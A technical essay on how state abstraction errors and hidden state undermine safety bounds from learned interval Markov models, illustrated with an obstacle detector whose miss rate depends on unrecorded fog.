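# State abstraction errors and hidden state in learned Markov models used for verification

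## How a learned Markov model produces a safety bound

Probabilistic verification methods bound the chance that a system, such as a car with a camera, a robot or a protocol for treating patients, does something dangerous. The system is usually too complicated to analyse directly, so the analyst works on a simplified model made up of a finite list of situations, called states, and a probability for each move from one state to another. The analyst estimates those probabilities from recorded runs and puts a margin of error around each. The analyst then computes the highest probability of a dangerous outcome that is consistent with those margins, and reports it with a confidence level.

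The confidence level accounts for the limited amount of data, but it is valid only if the model's states were well chosen. State abstraction error can occur when a single state groups situations that differ in some dangerous respect. The model can also have hidden state, meaning that something its states leave out, such as the weather, a worn part, or what happened a minute earlier, affects what happens next. Collecting more data fixes neither problem, and a bound can be wrong by orders of magnitude even if every statistical step behind it is correct.

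### Markov chains, decision processes and unsafe states

A Markov chain is a set of states together with a probability $P(s, s')$ of moving from each state $s$ to each state $s'$ in one step. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions. In state $s$, an agent or controller picks an action $a$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$. The rule for picking actions is called a policy, written $\pi$. Once the policy is fixed, an MDP becomes a Markov chain. Both models have the Markov property: given the current state (and action, in an MDP), the probability of the next state does not depend on the past.

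To ask about safety, the analyst marks some states as unsafe, say the set $U$, and asks for the probability that a run (one execution of the system from start to end) enters $U$ within $N$ steps. A short recursion answers this. Let $V_k(s)$ be the probability of reaching $U$ from $s$ within $k$ steps. Then $V_k(s)=1$ for every $s$ in $U$, $V_0(s)=0$ for every other state, and for those other states

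$$V_{k+1}(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,\pi(s),s')\,V_k(s').$$

After $N$ rounds of this update, $V_N$ at the starting state is the answer. The sum in each update relies on the Markov property because it uses the same $V_k(s')$ however the run reached $s'$. This is valid only if the path to $s'$ does not affect what happens afterward.

Models of this type are used when someone wants a numerical safety bound but has data instead of exact probabilities. Control engineers divide a continuous space of positions and speeds into tiles and use probability intervals to account for the detail lost within each tile. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys this practice alongside its uses in machine learning. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues,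 2026) builds such a model from sampled transitions and uses it to block choices that would push the risk over a limit. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to simulated vehicles that steer using noisy estimates of where things are. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) uses a learned model of sepsis treatment to look for dosage changes that would have helped under every model consistent with the data. Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI would extend the approach to far more capable systems, with a verifier that checks an AI system's behaviour against an explicit model of the world and returns a bound on harm.

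### An obstacle detector in clear weather and fog

A vehicle approaches an obstacle, and its camera takes five frames before it is too late to brake. The detector misses the obstacle in any one frame with probability 0.02 in clear weather and 0.5 in fog. Misses are independent given the weather. Fog occurs in 10% of runs and lasts for the whole run. The vehicle stops if the detector finds the obstacle in at least one frame, and collides with it otherwise.

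The analyst who builds the model does not record the weather. The abstract states are the number of misses so far, from 0 to 5, plus a state "stopped". The state with five misses is unsafe. From each count below five, the detector either misses the obstacle, with probability $p$, which raises the count by one, or detects it, with probability $1-p$, which leads to "stopped". The same $p$ applies to every count. To estimate it, the analyst labels 10,000 frames, each from a different run and picked without regard to weather, so about a tenth show fog. The detector misses the obstacle in 680 frames, or 6.8%, which is the expected rate for a mix of 90% clear and 10% foggy frames.

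### From counts to intervals

The first step is to choose the abstract states and an abstraction function that maps each concrete state, meaning a full description of the system, to one of them. In the detector model, the function keeps only the count of misses. Peper and colleagues give a more typical example, a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They divide its position into steps of 0.05 and its speed into steps of 0.005, which gives 1,008 tiles; a car at position −0.3 with speed 0.06 lands in tile (−6, 12). The choice of tiles can greatly change the result. In another of their tasks, where an agent has to reach a waypoint, the certified chance of success for the same system was 0.036 with tiles one unit wide and 0.9998 with tiles half a unit wide.

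Next comes counting. Suppose that the data contain $n$ visits to state $s$ with action $a$, and that $k$ of them led to $s'$. The natural estimate of $P(s,a,s')$ is $\hat p = k/n$, and the analyst needs an interval around it. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its mean, gives the simplest one. For $n$ independent trials with true probability $p$,

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat p-p|\ge c\,\big]\le 2e^{-2nc^2}.$$

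Setting the right-hand side equal to the error that one is willing to accept, $\tau$, and solving for $c$ gives an interval $\hat p\pm c$ with

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2n}}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) derives its confidence width for each transition this way. For the detector, with $\tau=0.05$ and $n=10{,}000$, $c$ is 0.0136, and the interval runs from 0.054 to 0.082.

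Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded random quantity, and so it wastes some of the information that each trial is a plain yes or no. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses that information. Its upper end is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer successes in $n$ trials would have probability only $\tau/2$; its lower end is the value at which $k$ or more successes would have probability $\tau/2$. In closed form, with $\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(q;a,b)$ for the $q$-quantile of the beta distribution, the ends are

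$$\check p=\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\tau}{2};\,k,\,n-k+1\right),\qquad \hat P=\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\tau}{2};\,k+1,\,n-k\right),$$

where $\check p$ is 0 if $k=0$ and $\hat P$ is 1 if $k=n$. For the detector this gives 0.0631 to 0.0731, well under half the width of the Hoeffding interval.

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, compared methods for computing these intervals. They require the interval to contain the true $p$ with probability at least $1-\tau$ for every $p$. Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson intervals meet this requirement, but several textbook intervals, including the Wald interval and the plain Wilson score, do not. Clopper–Pearson does best when $\hat p$ is near 0 or 1, which is where the probabilities in a safety model tend to lie. In their example, a die of unknown bias is thrown five times and one particular face never turns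 up. At 90% confidence, the Hoeffding interval for the probability of that face runs from 0 to 0.55, while the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval would be 0.45.

A model has many transitions, and the analyst wants all their intervals to be right at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities. With $m$ intervals and a total error allowance $\alpha$, giving each interval an allowance of $\tau=\alpha/m$ therefore keeps the total within $\alpha$, and the intervals need not be independent. The intervals widen only modestly because their width depends on $\tau$ through a logarithm. The valley-car model has about 23,000 transitions, and splitting $\alpha=0.05$ over all of them makes each Hoeffding interval a little less than twice as wide as it would be with $\tau=0.05$.

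Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that a state with one possible successor needs no estimate, and a state with two needs only one, since the two probabilities sum to 1. This applies to the detector, and because all its states share one $p$, the analyst can assign the entire 0.05 to a single interval. Together with better intervals, reducing the number of estimates in this way cut the number of samples in their experiments by up to a factor of 100.

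The error probability $\alpha$ has to be split across every interval in the model, but the algorithm that Peper and colleagues print divides it only by the number of possible position estimates at one tile. This gives confidence $1-\alpha$ for each tile separately. Their theorem requires that confidence for all 1,008 tiles together, which would mean dividing $\alpha$ further by the number of tiles.

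Transitions that never occur in the data are a separate problem. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that no number of samples can prove a transition impossible, since it may just be rare. The usual solution is to assume that every transition that exists has at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$. Once the lower bounds for the observed successors sum to more than $1-p_{\min}$, the remaining probability is less than $p_{\min}$, so there can't be another successor.

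### Solving for the worst case

With an interval on each transition the model becomes an interval MDP. It stands for a whole set of ordinary MDPs, one for each way of picking probabilities inside the intervals so that the probabilities out of each state and action add up to 1. Write $\mathcal P(s,a)$ for the distributions that the intervals allow at $s$ under $a$. The worst-case probability of reaching $U$ comes from the earlier recursion with a maximum inserted, a procedure known as robust value iteration:

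$$W_{k+1}(s)=\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,\pi(s))}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,W_k(s'),\qquad W_k(s)=1\ \text{for } s\in U.$$

This version applies when the policy is already fixed. When the designer still has to choose a policy, a minimum over actions goes in front of the maximum. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this form. Researchers often describe it as a game in which the controller picks actions and an opponent, "nature", picks the probabilities.

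Sorting the successors by value gives the maximum. Suilen and colleagues give the algorithm for a controller that maximises the value and a nature that minimises it; finding the largest unsafe probability requires the reverse order. For example, a state might have three successors: a collision, with value 1; a close approach, with value 0.2, the worst-case chance of a collision in the remaining steps; and an open road, with value 0. The data allow probabilities of 0.01 to 0.05 for the collision, 0.10 to 0.30 for the close approach and 0.60 to 0.85 for the open road.

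Start every successor at its lower end. That uses up 0.71 of the probability and leaves 0.29 to hand out. The collision has the highest value, so it goes up to its limit of 0.05, which costs 0.04. The close approach comes next and goes up to 0.30, which costs 0.20. The remaining 0.05 falls to the open road, which ends at 0.65. The updated value of the state is

$$0.05\times 1+0.30\times 0.2+0.65\times 0=0.11.$$

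Point estimates of 0.03, 0.20 and 0.77 would have given 0.07.

In the detector model each update is simpler still, since the worst choice is always the largest $p$ in the interval. After four misses, the worst-case probability of collision is 0.0731. After three it is $0.0731^2\approx 0.0053$, and continuing back to the start gives $0.0731^5\approx 2.1\times10^{-6}$. The Hoeffding interval would have given about $3.6\times10^{-6}$. The update allows a different $p$ at every frame although the model has only one, but this doesn't change the bound here because the worst choice is the same at every frame. For larger models the probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm do the calculation.

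### What the guarantee asserts

The end product is a statement with two probabilities in it, one inside the other:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\ \Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{run is unsafe})\le\beta\ \Big]\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The safety bound means that, with confidence $1-\alpha$ over the data, the probability of an unsafe run is at most $\beta$. Peper and colleagues prove a theorem of this form, stated for safe runs. For the detector, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\beta$ is 2.1 in a million.

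The interval misses the true $p$ in at most 5% of the data sets that the analyst might have collected ($\alpha = 0.05$), and for those data sets the method guarantees nothing. When the interval does contain $p$, $\beta$ bounds the chance of a crash in a single drive. Before any data are collected, the chance that the next certified vehicle crashes is therefore bounded only by $\alpha+\beta$. Even if everything else is in order, this is about 0.05 at a 95% confidence level, however small $\beta$ is.

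Using intervals improved safety in experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, who compared two ways of protecting a learning agent in three simulated environments, one of them a version of Pacman. Protection based on estimates without margins often let the agent fall short of the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. Protection based on intervals met the level wherever the researchers could construct it, but the agent earned somewhat less reward. The figures are rough because each measured safety rate rests on only 15 episodes, repeated for three random seeds. The environments are also MDPs by design, so the results are evidence that the method handles small samples, but not evidence about what happens when the states are wrong.

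For the two-level statement to hold, several things have to be true that the data-handling does not secure:

1. The recorded moves out of each state are independent draws from the same distribution.
2. The system runs in the environment that produced the data.
3. The analyst knows every possible successor, or at least a minimum probability for each.
4. Every abstract state is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, so that entering $U$ in the model and having an accident in the world are the same event.
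5. The controller in the model behaves like the one in the vehicle.
6. The true system is an MDP over the chosen states. In each abstract state, the action alone settles the probabilities of what comes next, whichever concrete state lies behind it and however the run got there.

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of bounds of this kind, urges practitioners to check a bound's assumptions before using it. Steier gives the example of applying a result for linear models to arbitrary neural-network features, which can give misleading confidence. The assumption that the system is an MDP over the chosen states can also fail without any visible error, because the method still produces estimated transition probabilities, confidence intervals and a $\beta$.

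Peper and colleagues offer a check on whether the environment has changed. They collect fresh data in the new setting and compute the probability that the new transition probabilities fall inside the old intervals. In the waypoint task this probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 in the original environment and 0 in each of ten shifted ones. But their formal model assumes that the state of the environment is drawn afresh at every time step, and lasting fog violates that assumption. A check of this kind on newly labelled detector frames with the same one-tenth share of fog would find the same 6.8% miss rate and would not flag a problem.

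### Sampling error and abstraction error

If the system is not an MDP over the chosen states, there is no single number that deserves the name $P(s,a,s')$. Different concrete states behind $s$ have different probabilities of moving to $s'$. Let $p(x)$ be that probability for the concrete state $x$, let $\bar p$ be the quantity that the pooled counts estimate, and let $\hat p$ be the estimate itself. Then

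$$\hat p-p(x)=\underbrace{(\hat p-\bar p)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{(\bar p-p(x))}_{\text{abstraction error}}.$$

Confidence intervals bound the sampling error, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The abstraction error does not depend on $n$. It is zero when, for each abstract state, all the concrete states that map to $s$ have the same probability of moving to it, which is the idea behind lumpability and bisimulation. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use "abstraction error" differently, for the distance between the learned and the true abstract model. More samples reduce that distance, and it counts as sampling error under the definition above.

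In the detector example $x$ includes the weather, $\bar p$ is 0.068, and $p(x)$ is 0.02 on a clear run and 0.5 on a foggy one. The abstraction error is 0.048 in clear weather and 0.432, with the opposite sign, in fog, against a sampling error that the interval holds to about 0.005. The true collision probability follows directly from the set-up:

$$0.9\times 0.02^5+0.1\times 0.5^5\approx 0.0031,$$

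or one run in 320. This is about 1,500 times the certified bound, and practically all of it comes from the foggy runs. The interval for $p$ is correct, since it does contain 0.068. If the analyst labels a million frames in place of 10,000 and finds the same miss rate, the upper end of the interval falls to 0.0685 and the certified bound to 1.5 in a million, while the vehicle goes on colliding in one run out of 320.

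## When a set of discrete states is Markovian

Mathematicians worked out exactly when merging states preserves the Markov property before anyone learned such models from data. Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, start from a Markov chain with known transition probabilities, partition its states into blocks so that each state belongs to exactly one block, and ask whether the sequence of blocks is also a Markov chain. The blocks correspond to abstract states.

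### The condition for every start

Kemeny and Snell call a chain lumpable with respect to a partition if the sequence of blocks is a Markov chain from every starting distribution, with the same transition probabilities each time. Later writers call this strong lumpability. It holds exactly when all members of a block have the same total probability of moving to each block. For any two states $x$ and $y$ in the same block, and for every block $C$,

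$$\sum_{z\in C}P(x,z)=\sum_{z\in C}P(y,z).$$

Only the totals have to agree, so $x$ and $y$ may move to different members of $C$.

If two states $x$ and $y$ in the same block had different total probabilities of moving to some block $C$, the transition probability from their block to $C$ would depend on which state the run started in. If the totals agree, a run's history can still change how likely it is to be in $x$ rather than $y$. But the probability of moving to $C$ is then an average of equal numbers, which is the same whatever the weights, so the history doesn't affect the prediction.

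The book's running example is the weather in the Land of Oz. After a rainy or snowy day, the next day has the same weather with probability 1/2 and each of the other two kinds with probability 1/4. After a nice day it rains or snows, with probability 1/2 each. Merging rain and snow into "bad weather" satisfies the condition, because a nice day follows either of them with probability 1/4. Merging nice and snowy days violates it, because rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 and a snowy day with probability 1/4. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) describes the loss of the Markov property as the typical result of merging states.

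### Partitions that work only from some starts

A chain is weakly lumpable if the sequence of blocks is a Markov chain from at least one starting distribution. Kemeny and Snell illustrate this with a three-state chain and a partition that merges states 2 and 3. State 2 stays put with probability 1/6 and moves to state 3 with probability 5/6, so it never moves directly to state 1. State 3 moves to state 1 with probability 7/8 and to state 2 with probability 1/8.

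If a run starts in the merged block and is twice as likely to be in state 3 as in state 2, that ratio holds after every step for as long as the run stays in the block, so the chance of moving to state 1 is always $\tfrac23\times\tfrac78=\tfrac{7}{12}$. If the run instead starts in state 3 for certain and is still in the block one step later, it must be in state 2, and its chance of moving to state 1 is 0. If it stays in the block for one more step, the chance becomes 35/48, or about 0.73. With this second start, the chance of moving to state 1 changes from step to step even though the abstract state is the same.

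Either of two conditions is enough for weak lumpability, because each makes the past useless for predicting the next block once the current block is known. The first is strong lumpability, in which knowing the exact concrete state would not change the prediction. The second is that the past carries no information about which concrete state in the current block the chain is in. Neither condition is necessary, and Kemeny and Snell build a weakly lumpable chain that satisfies neither.

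For a regular chain, meaning one that after enough steps can be in any state regardless of where it started, they also prove that if any starting distribution gives a Markov chain of blocks, then the long-run distribution does too, and every starting distribution that works gives the same transition probabilities. Safety models are usually not regular, though, because a run that has ended in a collision or a safe stop stays there, so the long-run distribution puts all its weight on the end states. *Lumpings of Algebraic Markov Chains arise from Subquotients* (2015) likewise notes that a result identifying only the long-run distribution as a valid start doesn't help with such absorbing chains.

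The transition probabilities between blocks can also depend on the initial distribution. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (Crane, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2024) gives a four-state example. State 1 moves to state 3 with probability 2/3 and to state 4 with probability 1/3. State 2 has these probabilities reversed, and states 3 and 4 are final. Merging states 1 and 2 gives a sequence of blocks that is a Markov chain for every initial distribution, because each run makes at most one move and has no history before it. But the probability of moving from the merged block to state 3 can be anything between 1/3 and 2/3, depending on the initial distribution. If state 3 were a collision, a model could be perfectly Markovian and still give the wrong collision probability for a new batch of runs with a different initial distribution.

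### Fog that changes every frame and fog that lasts

In a variant of the detector example, each frame has a 10% chance of fog, independent of earlier frames. A concrete state consists of the number of misses so far and the weather in the coming frame. Each count is a block of two states, one clear and one foggy, which lead to the next count with probabilities 0.02 and 0.5. Because these probabilities differ, the partition is not strongly lumpable.

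But the model without weather is exactly right if the first frame also has a 10% chance of fog. The weather ahead is a fresh draw at every count, so the probability of another miss is always

$$0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.5=0.068,$$

and the probability of five misses is $0.068^5\approx1.5\times10^{-6}$. The certified bound of $2.1\times10^{-6}$ would be valid. This is weak lumpability of the kind in which the past carries no information about the concrete state. A run known to start in fog breaks it. The first miss then has probability 0.5, and five misses have probability $0.5\times0.068^4\approx1.1\times10^{-5}$, about five times the certified bound.

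In the original example, the weather lasts for the whole run. Strong lumpability still fails, because the probability of a miss is 0.02 without fog and 0.5 with it. The 90/10 start no longer helps, because a miss is now evidence of fog, and the fog will still be there in the next frame. After one miss, the probability of another is 0.373, compared with 0.068 in the analyst's model.

As with the state in the four-state example, the count of misses determines the whole history, because a vehicle can reach a count of three only by way of one and two. A model with a separate miss probability for each count would therefore be a Markov chain from the 90/10 start. Its probabilities would be 0.068, 0.373, 0.493 and then almost exactly 0.5 twice, which multiply to 0.0031, the true collision probability. But these probabilities are correct only for that start. If half of next month's runs are foggy,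 the true collision probability is 0.016, about five times as high.

The analyst's model is cruder than this because it has one $p$ for all counts, so it in effect treats the frames as a stream of outcomes, miss or detection, in which earlier outcomes don't matter. If the camera keeps recording after a detection, the stream is not Markovian from the 90/10 start. Given a miss in the second frame, the probability of a miss in the third is 0.49 if the detector also missed in the first frame, and 0.30 if it did not.

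The stream still technically meets the definition of weak lumpability, because it is a Markov chain if the weather is known at the start to be clear (with miss probability 0.02) or foggy (with 0.5). Crane and colleagues analyse a similar small system. A pentagon with numbered corners lies on a table, and at each step it either stays still or turns by one place. An observer sees only the number at the top. The face that is up never changes, and it determines whether the numbers run upwards or downwards. The top number is a Markov chain exactly when the starting distribution fixes which face is up. Otherwise, an observer who has seen a 0 and then a 1 knows that a 0 cannot come next, while an observer who has seen only the 1 does not. So with lasting weather, some starting distributions make the stream a Markov chain, but the mixture of clear and foggy weather that vehicles actually meet does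 not.

### Actions and unsafe states

A controller that chooses actions needs a stronger condition, since two concrete states can behave alike under one action and differently under another. A wet road and a dry road are much the same to a car that holds its speed, and very different to one that brakes hard. Larsen and Skou defined a suitable equivalence for probabilistic systems with labelled actions, and Givan, Dean and Greig developed it for MDPs under the name stochastic bisimulation. A partition is a bisimulation if any two states $x$ and $y$ in the same block satisfy, for every action $a$ and every block $C$,

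$$\sum_{x'\in C}P(x,a,x')=\sum_{x'\in C}P(y,a,x').$$

This condition is strong lumpability, applied to each action separately. The states in a block must also agree on whatever the analyst cares about. In reinforcement learning, that is the reward. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) requires the states in a block to have the same reward for each action. In verification, it is the label, so a safe state and an unsafe state cannot share a block.

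Without the label, a partition that puts every concrete state into one block would satisfy the definition. Both sums would equal 1 for any pair of states and any action, so the transition condition would hold automatically. The resulting model, a single state that always moves to itself, is a Markov chain, but it can't be used to check any safety property. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) notes this degenerate case and the opposite one, in which no states are merged. It adds that for some chains no partition between these two extremes gives a Markov process, even one whose transitions depend on several past states.

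The label can also be used to find the coarsest valid partition when the concrete probabilities are known. The procedure starts with two blocks, unsafe and everything else, and repeatedly splits any block whose members have different probabilities of moving to some block, until nothing splits. In the detector example with lasting weather there are 14 concrete states, since each of the seven abstract states can occur in clear weather or in fog. The unsafe block holds the two states with five misses. The states with four misses split off first because only they can reach the unsafe block in one step. They also split from each other, because the probability of doing so is 0.02 in clear weather and 0.5 in fog. The states with three misses split off next, and so on down to zero. The two remaining states, "stopped in clear weather" and "stopped in fog", can stay together.

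The result has 12 blocks, while the analyst's model has seven. It leaves out only the weather after the run has ended, which is safe to ignore. Exact bisimulation usually shrinks a model only slightly, because real transition probabilities are rarely exactly equal. Approximate bisimulation tolerates small differences, but it introduces an error that has to be included in the bound.

### What lies behind an abstract state

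Bisimulation compares the futures of concrete states. Another approach looks at the probability of being in each of them. Vision-based learners often work with abstract states that a neural network has produced, and Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a definition of when these are good enough. Write $B_t(x\mid s_t)$ for the probability that the concrete state at time $t$ is $x$, given that the abstract state is $s_t$. Their definition requires that adding any number $k$ of earlier steps leaves this probability unchanged:

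$$B_t\big(x\mid s_t,\,a_{t-1},s_{t-1},\,\dots,\,a_{t-k},s_{t-k}\big)=B_t(x\mid s_t).$$

The condition must hold for a given starting distribution and every policy in a given class. It is the action-dependent version of Kemeny and Snell's case in which the past carries no information about the concrete state. The detector satisfies it when the weather changes every frame, since the chance of fog in the next frame is 10% after any history. When fog lasts, the stream of outcomes does not satisfy it, because a single miss raises the chance of fog from 10% to about 74%.

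Allen and colleagues chose this definition because it is stricter than the ordinary one, which requires only that the past add nothing to the prediction of the next abstract state and reward. A model that collapses everything into one state passes the ordinary test but fails theirs in any non-trivial MDP, because past actions give information about where the system is. For example, a car that has accelerated for ten seconds is probably not at rest. But in a system with only one action, such as the detector, the history of a one-state model contains no information. The collapsed model then passes even the stricter test, so a safety analyst still needs the rule about labels.

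Their definition is also weaker than a learned interval model requires, because it allows $B_t$ to change over time and with the policy. The transition probabilities between abstract states may then change too, but the usual method estimates one number per transition and applies it at every step.

When the condition fails, the learned model can be badly wrong, as an example with four concrete states and two actions shows. The abstraction merges the two middle states and keeps the two end states separate. Under uniformly random actions, each middle state accounts for half of the visits to the merged state, so the learned probability that action $a_0$ leads from there to the first end state is 0.5. But the MDP is deterministic, and if the agent entered the middle from the first end state, $a_0$ takes it back there with probability 1. The other action, $a_1$, keeps the agent in the middle for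 any number of steps. After $N$ repetitions of $a_1$, the outcome of $a_0$ depends on which end state the agent came from $N+1$ steps ago, so adding the last few steps to the state can't repair the model. In effect, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which it gets only an incomplete signal of the true state.

Allen and colleagues also prove that two conditions together are sufficient for the abstract states to be Markovian. First, the abstract states before and after a step must identify the action taken as accurately as the two concrete states do. Second, once the next abstract state is known, the current one must add no information about the next concrete state. They trained networks to satisfy both conditions approximately and tested them on a 6-by-6 grid that the learner could see only through noisy images. A learner using the trained abstract states did as well as one given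 its true position. So did a version trained on the action condition alone, although the four-state example meets that condition and is not Markovian. Good reward on a task is therefore weak evidence that the states are Markovian, and no evidence that estimated transition probabilities are accurate enough for a safety bound.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an even simpler example of losing the Markov property. From state 1, action $a$ leads to state 2a and action $b$ leads to state 2b. State 2a then leads to state 3, and 2b leads to state 4. If 2a and 2b are merged, the probability of moving from the merged state to state 3 under action $a$ is 1 if the previous action was $a$ and 0 if it was $b$. Remembering the previous action would restore the Markov property. Without it, no single transition probability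 describes the merged state, because the probability can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on how 2a and 2b are weighted.

### Markovian, sufficient, and valid for a new policy

People who call a set of states "Markovian" often mean more than that it has the Markov property. They may also assume that the states can express the safety property, or that the model will remain valid if the controller changes. One of these conditions can hold without the others.

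A set of states can be Markovian and still be unable to express the dangerous condition. Dividing the weather in the Land of Oz into good and bad meets the Kemeny–Snell condition exactly, but it groups snow with rain, so it doesn't help someone whose brakes fail only in snow. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) draws the general lesson that whether a system's behaviour looks Markovian depends on which of its properties one observes. Sometimes the state must also include some history. When the weather changes every frame, the outcome of the current frame is a Markovian state, but it doesn't include the number of earlier misses, so the detector model has a counter to express "five misses before the vehicle stops".

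The reverse also happens, and it is probably more dangerous because the model looks complete. The analyst's seven states represent the collision exactly, but their transition probabilities are wrong when fog persists. Checking that every tile or block is wholly safe or wholly unsafe does not detect this error.

A change of policy can invalidate a model that was accurate when the analyst built it. Suppose state 4 in the example of Vereecken and colleagues is unsafe, and the analyst records a controller that picks $a$ at state 1 in 99% of runs and $b$ in the rest. The learned model then gives a 1% chance of moving from the merged state to state 4, which is correct for runs of that controller from state 1. A new controller that always picks $b$ at state 1 ends up in state 4 every time, but the model still gives a 1% chance.

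This is especially worrying when the designer uses the learned model to choose the policy, as in the shielding method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, because the optimisation moves the controller away from the behaviour that produced the data. In the example, actions $a$ and $b$ at state 1 lead to the same abstract state with the same apparent risk, so an optimiser has no reason to avoid $b$. Starre and colleagues report that estimates from an abstract model converge, under suitable conditions, if the policy stays fixed or if the abstraction is a bisimulation. The limit may be specific to the policy in the first case but not in the second, because the states grouped together by a bisimulation have the same abstract transition probabilities for every action, so the policy's weighting of those states does not affect the result.

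Even if an abstraction is a bisimulation, the abstract model may not be able to represent the controller being verified. Allen and colleagues point out that their definition deals with policies that act alike in all the concrete states behind an abstract state, while bisimulation also covers policies that do not. A neural network that drives from raw camera images may well brake in one of two merged states and accelerate in the other. The transition probabilities for each action are still correct, but no rule that picks one action per abstract state reproduces the network's behavior. The analyst can account for this by taking the worst case over actions as well as transition probabilities. The bound then holds for every controller with the same available actions, including much worse ones than the network, so it may be too loose to certify the network.

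## What transition counts over merged states estimate

The concrete states merged into an abstract state may have different transition probabilities. The analyst's counts still give a single estimate for each abstract transition, and the analyst can put a confidence interval around it. That estimate is an average over the merged states, weighted according to how the analyst collected the data.

### The average behind the estimate

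Take one abstract state $s$, one action and one possible successor $s'$, and let $p(x)$ be, as before, the probability that the concrete state $x$ moves to $s'$. Suppose the data contain $n$ visits to $s$, of which $n_x$ happened in the concrete state $x$, and $k_x$ of those led to $s'$. The analyst sees only the totals $n$ and $k$, because the log does not record $x$. The estimate nevertheless splits into

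$$\hat p=\frac{k}{n}=\sum_x \frac{n_x}{n}\cdot\frac{k_x}{n_x}.$$

As the data grow, $k_x/n_x$ approaches $p(x)$. If the proportions in the log settle down, $n_x/n$ approaches a fixed share $w(x)$, and so

$$\hat p\;\to\;\bar p=\sum_x w(x)\,p(x),\qquad \sum_x w(x)=1.$$

The shares $w(x)$ are the aggregation weights.

In the detector example, suppose the analyst labels one frame from each of 1,000,000 runs, a tenth of them foggy. With weights of 0.9 for clear weather and 0.1 for fog, the estimate approaches the familiar 0.068, and the 99% Hoeffding interval has a half-width of

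$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2\times 10^6}}\approx 0.0016.$$

The interval runs from about 0.0664 to 0.0696. It is valid for the average miss probability, but it is far from the miss probability in either clear weather (0.02) or fog (0.5).

Each of the million frames was drawn by picking a run at random and then one frame from it, so the frames are independent trials, as Hoeffding's inequality requires, and each is a miss with probability exactly 0.068. A detector that missed 6.8% of frames in all weather would produce data with the same distribution, so no statistical test on these frames could tell the two detectors apart.

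If only 1% of the logged runs were foggy, perhaps because test drivers stay at home in bad weather, the estimate would approach $0.99\times0.02+0.01\times0.5=0.0248$, with an interval from 0.0232 to 0.0264. This interval does not overlap the earlier one, although the detector is the same and each interval is correct for its own log. In general, if a share $w$ of the logged frames is foggy, the estimate approaches $0.02+0.48\,w$, which can be anything from 0.02 to 0.5. With the 1% log, the five-frame calculation would certify a collision probability of about 1.3 in 100 million, although the true probability on the road is still one in 320.

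The share of fog in the log can be wrong even if the analyst samples runs fairly. Suppose the camera stops recording at the first detection or after five frames, whichever comes first, and the analyst uses every recorded frame. A clear run then contributes 1.02 frames on average and a foggy run 1.94, because recording continues after a miss. Fog therefore makes up 17% of the frames instead of 10%, and the estimated miss rate approaches 0.104, about 50% higher than it would be if fog made up 10% of the frames.

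Some recent definitions make the dependence on weights explicit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies learning from a fixed data set, defines an aggregated model by the true model, the grouping of states and the distribution of the data. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) defines the transition probabilities between groups as averages under a given distribution over states. Under such definitions, a complete description of an abstract model must include the weights as well as the system and the grouping.

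If the analyst knows that the values of $p(x)$ for the merged states differ by at most $\eta$, then their average $\bar p$ is within $\eta$ of each one, whatever the weights, and widening the interval by $\eta$ on each side covers them all. The analyst cannot get $\eta$ from the counts. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) obtains bounds that hold throughout each abstract region, but it assumes known Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast the probabilities change with the concrete state. For the detector, $\eta$ is 0.48, and an interval widened that much is close to useless.

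### How the exploring policy sets the weights

In a system with actions, the policy that collects the data influences which concrete states the system visits, and therefore the weights. Biçer, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning*, state the limit for a continuous system whose states an analyst has divided into tiles. Write $\gamma$ for the exploring policy and $\pi_\gamma(x)$ for the long-run share of time that the system spends in $x$ under that policy. With sums in place of their integrals, the fraction of recorded moves from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ converges to

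$$P^*(s,a,s')=\sum_{x\in s}\frac{\pi_\gamma(x)}{\pi_\gamma(s)}\sum_{x'\in s'}P(x,a,x'),$$

where $\pi_\gamma(s)$ is the total share of time spent in the tile. This is $\bar p$ with the weights written out.

The result requires that every tile and action keep recurring in the data and that the system have only one long-run distribution under the exploring policy. A hidden variable that never changes violates the second requirement. In one endless recording, the estimated miss rate would approach 0.5 if the fog never lifted and 0.02 if the weather stayed clear, but it would not approach 0.068 in either case.

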